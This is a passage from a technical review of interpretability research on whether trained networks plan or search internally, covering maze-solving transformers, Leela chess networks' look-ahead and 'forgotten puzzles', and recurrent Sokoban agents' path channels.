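Spies and colleagues examined two stronger models, Stan and Terry, each with about 19 million parameters and six layers. Stan solved 96.6% of test mazes and Terry 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they represent a token's position. Stan adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which adds position information only when an attention head compares two tokens.

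As described earlier, both models start to build the map in the first layer, by gathering each connection at its semicolon. Take this entry from the list of connections:

```
(2,4) <--> (3,4) ;
```

One cell is one token before the semicolon and the other is three tokens before it. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attend from the semicolon to those two positions and copy their contents.

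Stan's three heads divide the cells like the colours of a chessboard. One head mainly copies cells whose row and column numbers have an even sum, such as (2,4), and the other two mainly copy those with an odd sum, such as (3,4). Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection contains one cell of each colour.

This arrangement fails in long prompts. Beyond about the hundredth token, Stan's heads attend five and seven tokens back, to the previous connection. A complete 5×5 maze has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens, so Stan's training data may have contained few connections beyond that point.

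The team also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer, then used decision trees, which classify examples through a series of yes-or-no tests, to find the features that identified each connection. One feature was almost always enough in Terry, but Stan required two.

The features also matched the attention heads' outputs. When the team replaced a head's output at a semicolon with the head's average output from mazes without that connection, the corresponding features changed. In Stan, each head handled the same "colours" of cell in this test as in its attention patterns.

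Spies and colleagues suggest that Stan's two-part code arises because the model does not fully separate the map from information about position. Terry's simpler code fits this explanation, since rotary encoding adds no position vector to the token. But the comparison covers only one model of each kind, and they also differ in their number of heads.

### Rerouting a path by editing the map

Spies and colleagues then changed these features during a run to see whether the path changed. In one example, the maze in the prompt had a wall between (1,2) and (1,3), and they switched on Terry's feature for a connection between those cells. Terry then output a path that used the new passage. They repeated the test on 200 examples for each connection and counted a success when the model's path fitted the altered maze.

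Adding a connection worked better than removing one. The team suggests that the models rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. The editing method may also have contributed. To add a connection, the team set its feature to a high value at every semicolon. To remove one, they set the feature to zero, but the names of the two cells stayed in the prompt, where later layers could still read them.

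We can learn little about removal from Stan's results, because the team started these tests with mazes that had one extra connection, and Stan couldn't handle the longer prompts even before the edit. Every removal therefore failed. Additions left the prompt at its usual length, which allowed Stan to reach the 35% success rate mentioned earlier. This shows that Stan's later layers can use a map with more connections than its input layers can handle.

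Setting the added feature to the highest value observed for each connection was mostly more effective than using the same fixed value for every connection.

The edits show that the models use the map, but how much look-ahead they demonstrate depends on where the new passage lies. In the 5×5 maze from earlier sections, suppose an edit opens the wall at x or at y:

```
###########
#.......#.#
#.###.#.#.#
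#...#.#S..#
#####.#x#y#
#.....#E..#
#.###.###.#
#.#.....#.#
#.#######.#
#.........#
###########
```

Opening x puts the exit one step from S, so the model could succeed by checking which cells connect to S. Opening y makes the best route go right from S, then down and left. The new passage does not touch S, so a model that turns right because of it must be using information about a later step. Spies and colleagues combined results across many mazes without separating these two kinds of edit, so their experiment tested the model's map of the maze. Separating the edits would test whether the model looks ahead.

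### From the map to the route

In May 2023, tilker said the aim of the maze project was to understand what it looks like when a model is actually performing search. The two studies above identify the map, the heads that begin to build it and a head that may follow passages. They don't answer tilker's question, because they don't identify the procedure for choosing a branch at a fork.

Stan and Terry represent the connections after the first of their six layers, which leaves room in the other five for such a procedure to find a route. Several of the methods described earlier could solve mazes this small in five layers, so accuracy alone can't show which one the models use.

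*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) comes closest to explaining this step, though in a different task. Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to navigate using a record of earlier exploration. Each entry contained a place, an action, the next place and any reward. Given this record and its current location, the model had to choose the best action. It had never seen the vectors representing places in the test environments, so it had to work out the layout from the record.

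One test environment was a branching maze with 127 places and a reward at the end of one branch. Only the six places between the root and the reward require a choice of left or right branch. Everywhere else on the way to the reward, the right move is back towards the root. Fang and Rajan propose that the model works in three steps:

1. While it processes the record, it connects entries backwards from the reward and marks those on the route from the root.
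2. At its current location, it checks for marked entries that mention that place.
3. If it finds one, it reads off whether to go left or right. Otherwise it goes back towards the root.

Attention experiments support the second and third steps. The model still chose correctly when its last layer could attend only to entries about its current location. Limiting attention further to entries on the marked route did not worsen its choices, but limiting it to entries off the route did. Probes provide weaker evidence for the first step. They could identify entries near the two ends of the route, the reward and the root, in earlier layers than entries in between, as one would expect if the model built the route gradually.

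Fang and Rajan conclude that the model does not plan a path when it chooses an action, because entries from the middle of the route have little influence at that point. But the model may have used those entries earlier, when it marked the route. This suggests that a researcher who examines only the token where a maze model makes its choice could miss the planning, because the connections earlier in the prompt may already contain its results. In Stan and Terry's maze format, however, the exit comes after the list of connections, so a left-to-right model can't mark the route in that list.

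The proposed method never chooses between paths, so it isn't search, and the same is true of the earlier tree model's climb from the goal. When Fang and Rajan trained the same kind of model on open 5×5 grids, they found evidence that it used a simpler method, working out its position and the direction of the reward, then moving that way.

### Candidate routes in looped transformers

In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) trained a looped transformer that, like TRM, uses the same layers to update two sets of vectors. Only one update receives the maze directly. The standard version solved an average of 71.0% of 30×30 mazes over five training runs.

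The team translated both sets of vectors into mazes after every update. One set always produced a complete answer, even when it was wrong. The other left some cells undecided, and which cells were undecided changed from one update to the next. The updates to the second set also used more local attention. When both updates received the maze in the same way, this division nearly disappeared.

A complete draft beside an unfinished one could be part of a search, but it could also come from a model repairing a single draft without comparing alternatives. Shen and colleagues also caution that the translated images do not establish what each set of vectors computes. The output step was trained to read only the first set, so it may give a distorted picture of the second.

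HRM forms most of its route in the first update. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found that successful runs settled early, but that in rarer cases the model moved towards a wrong answer.

Rodrigues and Kang also found that accuracy per cell can hide damage to a route. When they set HRM's high-level vectors to zero at every step, accuracy per cell changed little, but the share of valid routes fell by 32.5 percentage points, since a few wrong cells are enough to break a long path.

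### Solutions that appear all at once

Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, argues that a network can solve mazes without sequential search. The model is a transformer with eight layers and about 20 million parameters, trained on a million pairs of images. It gradually changes a picture of an unsolved maze into one with the solution drawn in red. During training, it sees blends of the two pictures,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

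where $x_0$ is the unsolved maze, $x_1$ is the solved one and *t* runs from 0 to 1. The model learns to predict the change $x_1 - x_0$. To solve a new maze, it starts from the unsolved picture and adds a fraction of its predicted change at each step.

Medeiros followed 20 mazes through 50 steps. The test detected none of the solution path up to *t* = 0.68, 24.8% of it at 0.70, and 99.6% at 0.72. The start, middle and end of the path appeared together in every maze. Medeiros compares this to a moment of insight and takes it as evidence that the model sees the solution as a whole.

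The path's sudden appearance could come from how the test detects red. A path cell changes from white to red, so its green and blue values should fall steadily from 1 to 0, reaching 0.30 at *t* = 0.70. A test that counted a cell as red once those values dropped below about 0.3 would detect none of the path before *t* = 0.70, part of it at 0.70 and nearly all of it at 0.72. This would happen in every maze, even if the model had computed the whole route at the first step.

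Other results in the same paper suggest that it had. A faint pink often appears along the entire route in the first few steps. Five steps give almost the same path as 100, with overlap scores of 96.9% and 97.3%, so the predicted change must stay nearly constant.

A better test would extend the model's prediction at each step to the end by calculating $x_t + (1-t)\,v$, where *v* is the predicted change. This would show the solution the model is heading for, even if it is faint in the picture. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) used an equivalent calculation on models that generate videos of a maze being solved. By the fifth step, the predicted routes agreed 93% with the final ones, on average over 163 small mazes.

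Even if all 20 sampled mazes behave alike, up to 14% of mazes could behave differently, at the 95% confidence level. A larger sample still wouldn't rule out internal search, because the model runs all eight layers before it changes the picture. It could trace or compare paths across those layers and then draw the answer everywhere at once. Medeiros did not examine the activations and lists doing so as future work.

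The mazes also allow shortcuts. They have no loops, so filling in dead ends would solve them, and they always start at the top left and end at the bottom right. The scores measure how closely the pictures match but do not check whether the red path connects the start to the exit.

Other image-based models do show more than one route. In an example from *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026), the early steps of generating a video show a robot taking both the upper and lower routes through a maze, before the model settles on one. The paper likens this to breadth-first search. It looks more like comparing candidate routes than anything in *TACIT* does, but an uncertain model could also blend two possible videos without evaluating either route.

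## What was found in chess

The maze studies found a map inside the network but not the procedure that chooses a route. In chess, researchers can study the choice more directly, because Leela's network receives the whole board as input and they can test whether later moves affect the present one. In some positions they do, but it is less clear whether the network compares lines of play, follows one or two of them, or recognises familiar tactics.

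Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network, the part that chooses moves. It has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. The team first fine-tuned the network to ignore earlier positions in the game, so they could alter a board without inventing a history for it.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Each of the 22,500 puzzles that the team selected from Lichess has a single winning line of at least three moves. The first and third moves belong to the player and the second is the opponent's reply. The weaker network that helped filter the original 900,000 puzzles has only 390,000 parameters. To stay in the set, a puzzle had to meet three conditions:

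- The weaker network gave none of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The last condition selects lines in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. Otherwise the third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose, and no probe could predict it reliably.

In the team's main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. This simplified position, with White's pieces in capitals, allows the same three moves:

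```
8  . . . . . . r k
7  . . . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . R . N . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The knight gives check on g6. Black's king has no free square, so the pawn on h7 must capture the knight, which opens the h-file for the rook. Without the rook move that follows, White has only lost a knight.

Activation patching also needs a similar board on which the winning move fails. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network's probability for that move, then chose the one that changed the weaker network's preferences least. In the position above, adding a black pawn on h6 would block the rook's line to the king. This matters only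 to a solver that considers the rook's later move. The changed square was also h6 in the team's own example.

### Three lines of evidence

In the first experiment, the team copied the vector for one square at a time from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the move's probability.

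In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, because it is the only square where the two inputs differ. Patching g6 has the largest effect in the late layers, because Leela scores a move from its starting and ending squares. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land on the third move.

The same happened across the puzzles. Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The strongest effect among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce it from 50% to 37%.

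The second line of evidence is an attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), which had by far the largest average effect when the team patched heads one at a time. It often copies information from the third move's destination square to the first move's, which in the example means from h4 to g6. In 29.8% of puzzles, this link was the strongest of the head's 4,096 possible links between squares. Cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

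Other heads seem to help work out what the third move would achieve. The team found 78 heads that attend along the paths of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles longer than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from the square it moves to. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

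For the third line of evidence, the team trained a probe to find the third move's destination, $t_3$, given the first move's destination, $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector for square *y*, and the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c* are learned in training. The formula is modeled on how L12H12 matches two squares. The probe reached its 92% accuracy after layer 12.

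The probe identifies what the network stores about the third move, and patching shows that the network uses the information stored on that move's target square. Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles.

### How the choice of puzzles limits the claim

The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, which already consisted of unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela uses look-ahead in some positions.

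Most puzzles in the set involve sacrifices, and these produced the strongest results. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, nearly all the effects were weaker. The result for L12H12 reversed, and the single link mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. That part of the evidence therefore applies to sacrifices, not to difficult positions in general.

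The team kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because there is no reason to expect Leela to represent the correct line when it gets a puzzle wrong. So the results also don't show how often look-ahead fails, and the 92% is not an estimate of how often Leela anticipates the best third move in ordinary play.

The weaker network has less than 0.4% as many parameters as Leela, so Leela could outperform it by looking ahead or just by having learned many more tactical patterns. Removing the positions that the weaker network can solve therefore rules out simple heuristics as an explanation for Leela's success, but not complicated ones.

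Patching the destination square of the opponent's reply also had little effect, even in puzzles where that square differed from the first move's destination. The team suggests that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that disrupting it does not make the first move look worse. A chess search normally has to check that a plan works against the opponent's best reply, and puzzles with forced replies can't show whether Leela does this.

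### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

Diogo Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025). Cruz sorted the puzzles by numbering each destination square in order of first appearance, so that moves to the same square share a number. The example above is of type 112, because the first move and the pawn's capture both land on g6 and the rook then lands elsewhere. Cruz found that different heads matter in different types of puzzle.

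| Type | What happens | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that moved, then the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | None has a strong effect |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None has a strong effect |

L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate.

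In five-move puzzles, how much the fifth move's destination mattered depended on the same kind of pattern. Patching that square had a strong effect in type 11223, where the last three moves follow the same pattern as 112. The effect was smaller in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for the third, fifth and seventh moves, and that these respond to a pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the line.

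The seventh move, counting the present one, is the player's fourth turn and seems to be close to the limit. A probe found the move's destination more often on Leela than on an untrained network, but its accuracy was low.

A mechanism that works at several distances is more general than a stored response to one position. But a procedure for looking ahead should also work when the opponent doesn't capture on the square the player just moved to, and the evidence that it does is much weaker. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

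### Two good moves at once

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. The test used 609 positions where Leela gave about 50% probability to each of two good first moves, A and B. Each first move led to a different third move, and the four moves all ended on different squares.

Patching the destination square of line B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose line A, and patching the corresponding square in line A often made it more likely to choose line B. The same forward pass therefore contained information about both lines, and both affected the choice. When both lines had the capture pattern that attention head L12H12 responds to, the head carried information back along each line separately.

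This goes beyond following a single line, but it doesn't require the network to compare the two. Suppose the moves have scores *a* and *b* and all other moves are negligible. The probability of A is then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b-a}}.$$

Damaging the information that supports B lowers its score, *b*. This would raise the probability of A even if the network calculated the two scores independently, because the output step turns them into probabilities that sum to 1.

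Whether this counts as search depends on how much selection the term requires. The network scores several moves using information about what could follow each one, then plays the one with the highest score, which fits a broad reading of the definition used here. A chess engine also compares the opponent's possible replies within each line and drops lines that turn out badly.

### Separate pathways for different moves

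Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that different moves rely on mostly different features, as we would expect if the network scores moves independently. They studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, and trained sparse replacements for its MLP and attention layers. The replacements imitate the original layers using a small number of active features at a time.

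For a chosen move, the team removed each active feature in turn and selected those whose removal most changed the move's probability. They then measured how the selected features affected one another, and they call the result a reasoning pathway. Some features had simple meanings, such as the location of an enemy knight. The labels for tactical features were less exact. The team links one feature to checkmate threats by the opponent's queen, but such a threat was present only 67% of the time the feature was active, and the feature was active for only 10% of such threats.

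The team compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. It measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one set.

| Positions | Overlap | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | About 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Two moves close in probability | 8.39% | About 15 |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% | About 24 |

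Features also had a much larger effect on their own pathway than on the other one. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, compared with 1.8% in the other pathway.

Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. It supports Cruz's finding that one pass can carry information about several candidates, but it also suggests that the candidates interact little before the output. In a search that abandons one line for another, by contrast, a bad result in the first line should affect the second. Some of the separation comes from the network's design. By the last layer, nearly all the influential features were on the squares where the chosen move starts and ends, which is expected because the output step reads only those squares.

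One example of a pathway comes from a position where White's queen can take a pawn on h7 and give checkmate at once, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 assigned this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it assigned to a pawn capture. Three attention features carried information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and cutting those links reduced the queen move's probability to 23.4%. The team then copied a feature for the enemy rook's defence onto h7, as if the rook protected the pawn, and the probability fell to 9.3%.

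Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower probability BT4 gave the move with the pawn in place to features that give too much weight to defence. A search that tried every legal move would always find checkmate in one, with or without the pawn. The features in this example describe attack and defence on the current board. The team also reports a pathway that includes look-ahead, but the overlap measurements do not show how many moves ahead the features reach.

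### Correct moves that disappear in the last layer

In some positions, Leela also favours a winning move partway through its computation but then chooses a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, and they call such positions "forgotten puzzles".

The team mainly used the logit lens, which they adapted to Leela by switching off the later layers but keeping the steps that rescale the vectors. The policy head then turned the vectors for all 64 squares into move probabilities. The table shows how well the network played when the team read its moves from different layers (counting from 0), and the probabilities of two moves in one puzzle, in per cent.

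| Read after layer | Tournament rating | Knight to g3 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 997 | 26.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1082 | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 1356 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| 13 | 1670 | 49.2 | 9.6 |
| 14 (final) | 2268 | 87.6 | 0.2 |

The solution starts with a knight sacrifice on g3. White's pawn captures the knight, and Black's rook gives checkmate on h6. At layer 12 the lens favours the rook move, which is right but two moves too early. Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as a preference for bringing the rook into the attack. The lens may instead be decoding the planned third move as a move to play now. One could test this by counting how often the lens favours the third move at this depth when that move is already legal.

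In a forgotten puzzle, the correct move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one example, sacrificing the queen on b1 forces checkmate on the player's next turn. The sacrifice had a probability of 57.0% after layer 13 but only 36.0% in the final output, just behind a quiet pawn move with 36.1%.

Forgotten puzzles are common. The team used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also appeared with several other Leela networks.

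### Does look-ahead still work in forgotten puzzles?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination mattered in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

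So look-ahead still operates when Leela chooses the wrong move. It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the correct move in the earlier layers. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% of forgotten puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, and many are both. Earlier layers tend to favour checks and captures, so some correct moves could appear there without look-ahead.

The team tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. When they cut the link in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. Cutting a similar link in L13H3 as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because information about the third move can also travel by other routes.

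Leela has a second output, the value head, that uses the same layers to predict whether the player will win, draw or lose. In forgotten puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. For the queen sacrifice on b1, the estimate rose from 8.3% to 99.3%. If the network had fully worked out the win in advance, one might expect the estimates before the move to be higher.

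Sandmann and colleagues offer a different explanation. The value head learns to predict results under the kind of play it was trained on, so it should give a low estimate if the network is unlikely to find the winning move. Their calculations support this. When they weight the estimate after each legal move by Leela's probability of playing that move, the average winning chance is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The low first estimate therefore doesn't rule out a correct line elsewhere in the network, but it is a reason not to say Leela had solved the puzzle.

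### Steering against safe play

The team suspected that the late layers reject these moves because they favour safe play. In chess terms, this means protecting one's king and limiting the opponent's threats. To measure such preferences, they used the hand-written evaluation terms in Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. For a property *c*, such as the safety of one's king, they calculated

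$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move *m* at layer $\ell$ and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the property. In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They put less weight on creating threats.

The team then pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The most effective setting was at layer 13 and reduced the preference for limiting the opponent's threats. They chose this setting using a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Random directions were much less effective. When the team let a program choose among all of Stockfish's terms, it picked one related to safety in all 200 repeated trials.

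This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the wrong choices, but weaker evidence that steering restores a solution the network had already found. On the general puzzles, the same setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones but also solved 34.4% of those that Leela had not solved at any layer. Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggressive moves should help even where the network has no correct line to restore. With this setting, Leela solved 519 general puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved.

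The override seems to happen mainly in the final MLP layer. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention layer, so only the MLP layer could have changed the ranking. That layer usually helps, raising the rating from 1670 to 2268. Litman's finding that the model uses deeper attention layers when a higher rating is requested also shows that late layers matter for strong play, but not that they look further ahead.

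Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training target was the cause, since Leela learns to imitate its own search. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93.1% of the visits, so the target would have favored it. Their explanation is that caution works well in most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong.

### Search, look-ahead or tactical patterns?

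The evidence fits three readings to different degrees.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Two lines can affect the choice in one pass, and candidate moves have separate pathways | Little sign that the network compares replies or that one line affects another |
| Look-ahead along a few lines | The network represents the third move and uses it | The clearest results come from sacrifices with forced replies |
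| Tactical patterns placed on future squares | The mechanisms depend on captures and checkmate, and BT4 can miss a checkmate in one | Similar mechanisms work at the third, fifth and seventh moves |

The evidence is strongest for look-ahead along a few lines of play. On the earlier graded standard, the evidence from the sacrifice puzzles reaches grade 3, because changing the network's representation of a future move changes the move it chooses now. Cruz's positions with two good moves give some evidence for grade 4. Nobody has shown that the network evaluates alternatives and chooses among them on that basis, as grade 5 requires.

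The pattern reading is consistent with this. Leela could have learned that a knight check on g6 is strong when a rook can reach the h-file and the king is trapped. To apply such a pattern, it might mark h4 as the rook's destination and pass that information to g6. This would still be look-ahead as defined here. But the network would not have to work out the position after the pawn captures, and it could fail when an unusual detail stops a familiar tactic from working.

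Leela's input already encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. This makes it easier for the network to learn attention heads that follow a rook's or knight's path, so such heads don't by themselves show that it simulates moves. Monroe and colleagues give an example from a related network in which one part of the attention picks out squares a rook's move away and another picks out important pieces. Together, these parts direct attention from a white rook's square to a pinned black knight. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary and leave open how these parts support planning.

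Their playing results also show that the network's internal look-ahead is incomplete. One of their Leela networks solved 93.5% of a set of puzzles when it chose moves directly, and 97.2% when a program tried every legal move and picked the one with the best predicted result. This one-move external search therefore more than halved the failures. The two methods use different outputs of the network, but a thorough internal search should have left less room for improvement.

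Positions with several plausible replies would be a better test of search. A researcher could choose a sacrifice that works against all replies but one, then change the board so that this reply fails too. A network that searches should switch to the sacrifice, and patching the square of that reply should affect its choice. Unfamiliar tactics would help separate look-ahead from stored patterns. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where a learned pattern could point to the wrong move but a procedure that follows the consequences of each move might adapt.

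## What was found in Sokoban and other non-transformer agents

The most detailed account of how a trained network plans describes a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Researchers studied it in the same way as the maze and chess models. Like the looped transformers, it reuses its weights, so it can apply one learned routine many times to extend a plan.

### An agent trained only by reward

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, DRC(3,3). Each Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area surrounded by walls. The agent sees the whole board. It earns points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing the level, and loses a small amount with every step. Its training included no example solutions and no search program.

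The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these grids with kernels, small sets of weights that combine a square's values with those of its neighbours. It uses the same kernels at every square and every tick, and carries the grids over from one move to the next.

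DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest of three sets. Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait up to ten steps at the start of a level, which let them solve about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. An agent that only reacted to the current board would gain little from seeing the same board again.

### Reading the plan from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for its plans with linear probes. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe received only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, so it could hardly have computed the plan itself,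 and it performed far better than a probe given the raw board.

The agent does not seem to store its plan as a numbered list of moves. Even when given a whole layer as input, probes for its action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. Someone using only those probes might have concluded that the agent barely plans.

Bush and colleagues decoded the plan after every tick to see how it formed. In their examples, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and a longer route sometimes replaces one that runs into an obstacle. When they held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plans came to match its later behaviour more closely.

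To test whether the agent uses these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares success rates, in per cent, with those for random vectors of similar size.

| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
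|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent therefore follows the plan that the probes decode. However, the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The edits also suppress the short route directly, so they don't show how the agent normally chooses between two routes.

### Walking in circles to gain time

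Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in another DRC(3,3). Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Letting the agent wait for six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early in those levels, before it had a plan for the rest.

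The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early ones. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles seem to matter mainly because they give the agent more time to compute.

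### How the network builds a plan

Some of the same researchers then examined this network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, which they called path channels, directly record planned movements. For example, a high value at a square in a "box down" channel means the agent plans to push a box down from that square.

In this simplified level, P is the player, B is a box and T is a target. The arrows show where the "down" and "right" channels would be active for two equally long plans.

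```
 level        down first    right first
########      ########      ########
#P.....#      #P.....#      #P.....#
#.B....#      #.v....#      #.>>v..#
#......#      #.v....#      #...v..#
#...T..#      #.>>T..#      #...T..#
#......#      #......#      #......#
########      ########      ########
```

The network builds and chooses a plan as follows:

1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to the box and the target.
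2. **Extend.** Other kernels copy this activity to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Some continue in a straight line and others turn a corner. The straight ones are stronger, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which keep a path from running through them.
4. **Prune.** The extension kernels also carry negative values back along a blocked path. This erases its last few steps and lets an alternative grow.
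5. **Choose.** Where two plans need different pushes from the same square, as they do at B, each direction suppresses the other. The stronger one wins.

Separate channels hold planned pushes more than about ten steps away, so the plans for two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times without cancelling out.

### Testing the mechanism

To test the path channels, the team erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the board. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

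To test pruning, the team took cases where a negative value seemed to have erased part of a plan and made that value positive. The plan then survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses. To test the choice between plans, the team used a level with two equally good routes and removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active.

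The mechanism also explains a failure on large boards. The network's output layers accept only 10×10 boards, so the team replaced them with a probe that reads the next move. The network could then solve a 20×20 level but not a 40×40 version of it, because activity faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the team strengthened the kernels that update the network's memory, including the extension kernels, the network solved the 40×40 level without further training. The paper's main text gives the multiplier as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

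Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. The account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

AI systems have had more trouble discovering this kind of mechanism than the plans themselves. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes an experiment in which a group of AI research agents, without web access, investigated whether a trained Sokoban agent plans. On average, they recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings, but they missed that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends. The percentage may overstate their ability to make discoveries, since the underlying language models' training data could have included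 the original paper.

### Does the Sokoban agent search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. They had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The network may not need a separate score, because the later work indicates that the strength of a path's own activity determines whether that path survives.

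This fits this report's definition of search better than anything found in the transformers. The network holds several candidate paths at once, and interfering with how it compares them changes the result. This evidence reaches grade 5 of the earlier standard, though the clearest demonstrations come from a few specially built levels.

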